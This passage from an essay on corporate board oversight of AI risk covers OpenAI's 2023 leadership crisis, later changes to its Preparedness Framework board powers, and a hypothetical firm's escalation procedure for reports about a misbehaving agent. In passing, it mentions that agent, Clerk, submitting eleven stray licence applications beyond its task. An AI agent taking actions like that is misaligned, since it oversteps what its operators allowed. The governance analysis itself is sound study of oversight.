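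Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, disputed part of Toner's account, writing in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That explains why executives might not have thought to mention it. It also shows that executives may consider something routine that directors will later wish they had known.

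The dismissal was reversed within days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that by Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday it named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless they were brought back and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

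The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft's offer made that power mostly ineffective in practice. Threatening to resign is much easier with another job waiting, and the staff letter cited Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for everyone. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the directors had given them no detailed reason to risk losing it. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew about the dismissal in advance.

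The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, but not the full report. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

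The directors who commissioned the review held their seats under the deal that brought Altman back, so the review's judgment of him deserves some caution. Its criticisms of the dismissal process are easier to accept because Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, also testified that the process was rushed.

A hearing carries a risk that the review's summary doesn't account for. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. If they were right, giving him a week to respond would also have given him time to organise against them. Tarnbrook reduces this problem by preserving the records and holding the release before anyone hears from the chief executive. He can still lobby the directors, but he can't change the evidence or ship the product while they decide.

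The crisis began with distrust of a person, so it is a poor guide to how a board would handle a report about a misbehaving agent. Directors who postpone one product by three weeks ask far less of staff and investors and probably face far less resistance.

### A narrower power, and less information to use it with

Less than four weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI gave its directors a power of that smaller kind. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the chief executive or a delegate made decisions by default, but the board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) explained that this let directors hold back a model even if the company's leadership considered it safe.

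The policy also gave directors the information they needed to use this power. The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, sent a monthly report to both the board and management. When the internal Safety Advisory Group passed a case to management, the group's chair had to share the case with the board. Directors were to receive suitable documents "without needing to proactively ask".

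The monthly report was the more dependable of the two, because management could make decisions without involving the advisory group. But management could change how often the report came out, and it also appointed the group's members, who were to recommend the least disruptive steps that would keep the business safe.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The next version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept the board's power to reverse decisions in almost the same words. Its rules on decision-making no longer mention the monthly report or documents sent without a request. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and has to request anything else.

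| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Can the board reverse it? | Yes | Yes |
| What directors receive without asking | Monthly risk reports, cases sent to management, other suitable documents | "Visibility into processes" |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritized" in favour of continuous testing |

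The power still exists on paper. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, it described the older framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of how the company governs deployment. Staff must present material changes to the new policy to the safety committee. For incidents, the document mentions an internal response plan that covers severity ratings and "notifying appropriate internal teams", but it doesn't state whether those teams include any director.

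The team that wrote the monthly reports may also no longer exist. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI's directors may still get frequent briefings that no public policy describes. But the 2023 policy gave them a reason to ask questions every month, while under the later rules, whether they ask depends on their own curiosity or on management.

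It is also hard to judge how the board would use the power. Both worked examples in the 2023 policy end with directors letting management's decision stand. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That is evidence that the company will hold a model back, but it doesn't show what the directors would do if the chief executive wanted to release one.

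### Who can overrule the directors

Shareholders elect directors, so whoever holds most of the votes can usually replace them. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If Tarnbrook's chief executive had founded the company and kept 60% of the votes, he could probably remove Oyen the day after she held up Clerk. Delaware's default rules let a majority act by written consent, so he wouldn't need to call a meeting.

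At many start-ups, investors hold the votes instead. Fan and Nguyen describe one company where a single venture capital firm held more than 65% of the stock, and another where a firm held 60% and the founder 3%. These investors often choose directors and can veto major decisions. They may restrain a reckless founder, but they also want the product on sale, so an independent director who postpones it may face opposition from both the founder and the investors.

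A chief executive who owns no shares can also influence a board by suggesting who should join it. A director he suggested may find it awkward to order an inquiry into his favourite project. Having independent directors choose their own successors helps, though they will still tend to pick people they know from the same industry.

A procedure can't take control away from a majority owner, but it can make the use of that control visible. At Tarnbrook, removing a named recipient while a report is open is itself a trigger, and the company secretary notifies the outside auditor that day. A founder can still remove the recipient if he is willing to explain why.

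Directors also have limited time. People Matters reports that organisations in another IBM study had an average of 54 AI-related incidents in a year. If a risk committee spent four hours on each, every member would spend 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. No board could do that well, so Tarnbrook reserves the five-day procedure for events that meet a short list of triggers. The outside engineer helps with the directors' lack of expertise, but she can't decide for them how much risk to accept.

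Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. Such a committee would have given OpenAI's directors a regular place to raise concerns and record the answers, perhaps long before November 2023. It would not have changed Microsoft's offer, and its members would have faced the same staff letter.

### How often leaders change anything

The IBM survey gives a rough idea of what happens after an AI incident reaches the top of an organization. Four in five of the 3,221 executives surveyed reported such an incident, and 40% of those reported a change to AI governance policy or framework. About 1,030 executives, or roughly a third of those surveyed, therefore reported both.

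The polling firm Censuswide questioned the executives between 14 and 24 September 2026, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026). They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM paid for the survey and sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits if companies worry about their governance. The answers are also self-reported and unaudited.

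The 40% figure could understate or overstate how often companies act on an incident. As Nordqvist points out, a company might respond with training or a software fix and leave its policy alone. Another might add a paragraph to its policy and leave the faulty agent running. The survey also groups boards with senior executives, so it would be more useful to know how often independent directors heard of an incident and paused a product.

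Fifty-six percent of the executives said that when their company wants to deploy AI before its governance is ready, it goes ahead within agreed risk limits while the governance catches up. Another 33% said it delays. Going ahead may be sensible if the limits are good, but a director who wants to stop a product will probably be arguing against normal practice at most of these companies.

### When the board does not act

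Tarnbrook's deadline is meant for a board that doesn't decide. If the risk committee hasn't recorded a decision by the end of day five, the hold on Clerk continues and a program notifies the outside auditor that a report is overdue. The notice contains the case number and no details, but an auditor's question is embarrassing enough to get most committees to meet.

A board can get around the requirement to record a decision by writing "noted, no action required" on every report. A program can check that a decision exists but not that anyone thought about it. The committee must therefore give reasons that address the outside engineer's main finding, and the auditor reads a sample of those reasons each year. These checks are better at catching lazy decisions than bad decisions the board has thought hard about.

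The auditor is also a weak backstop because the company pays it, it may know very little about AI agents, and it can't stop a release. Trustees who can replace directors, as at Anthropic, are too slow for a single emergency but more useful against a board that ignores repeated warnings.

The strongest second step would be to send the report to a regulator, because only a government can compel a company to act. Charnock and colleagues reserve this step for exceptional cases. The main argument against making it routine is the number of false alarms. If 50 companies each copied seven alerts a month to one agency, as many as Oyen might get with a realistic checker, the agency would receive 350 a month, about 265 of them false.

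Sending reports to a regulator could also make them less frank. A tester who knows her note may reach the government within a week will probably show it to a lawyer first, and the directors will get the lawyer's version. It is better to forward a report only when the board misses its deadline on the gravest events, such as stolen model weights. The regulator also needs the staff and legal authority to respond. Tarnbrook has no AI regulator with both, so its reports go no further than the auditor. It still tells the city licensing office about the eleven applications, because that office has to deal with them.

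If the formal steps fail, an employee can take the matter elsewhere. Schuett suggests internal audit as a first contact point for whistleblowers, so they can approach someone who doesn't work for the managers concerned. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who take serious safety concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law would not protect Tarnbrook's tester, whose employer builds on somebody else's model. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and a stray licence application may not be illegal.

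An employee who goes public may also not know that the directors hired an engineer who found the problem harmless, and she could reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Giving her the written reasons makes it less likely that she will act without knowing what the directors found. Outsiders also can't count on employees to side with a board against management. At OpenAI in 2023, about 96% of employees demanded that the directors resign.

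Routine publication means that disclosure doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators working inside AI developers publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing any recommendations the company hasn't addressed. The company could redact sensitive details, but it couldn't remove findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would tell readers if the redactions affected the conclusions. The company would then publish its plan for responding.

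A quarterly report comes too late to stop the incident it describes. It can help an attacker if the redactions are careless, and a plaintiff's lawyer will read it closely. Directors who expect publication may also write blander reasons for their decisions, which would make the private record less useful. Tarnbrook compromises by publishing three numbers each year: how many reports reached Oyen, how many led the committee to delay or change something, and how many passed the deadline without a decision. It publishes accounts of individual incidents six months after the engineers fix the fault. A customer choosing accounting software could learn something from the third number even if the other two were hard to interpret.
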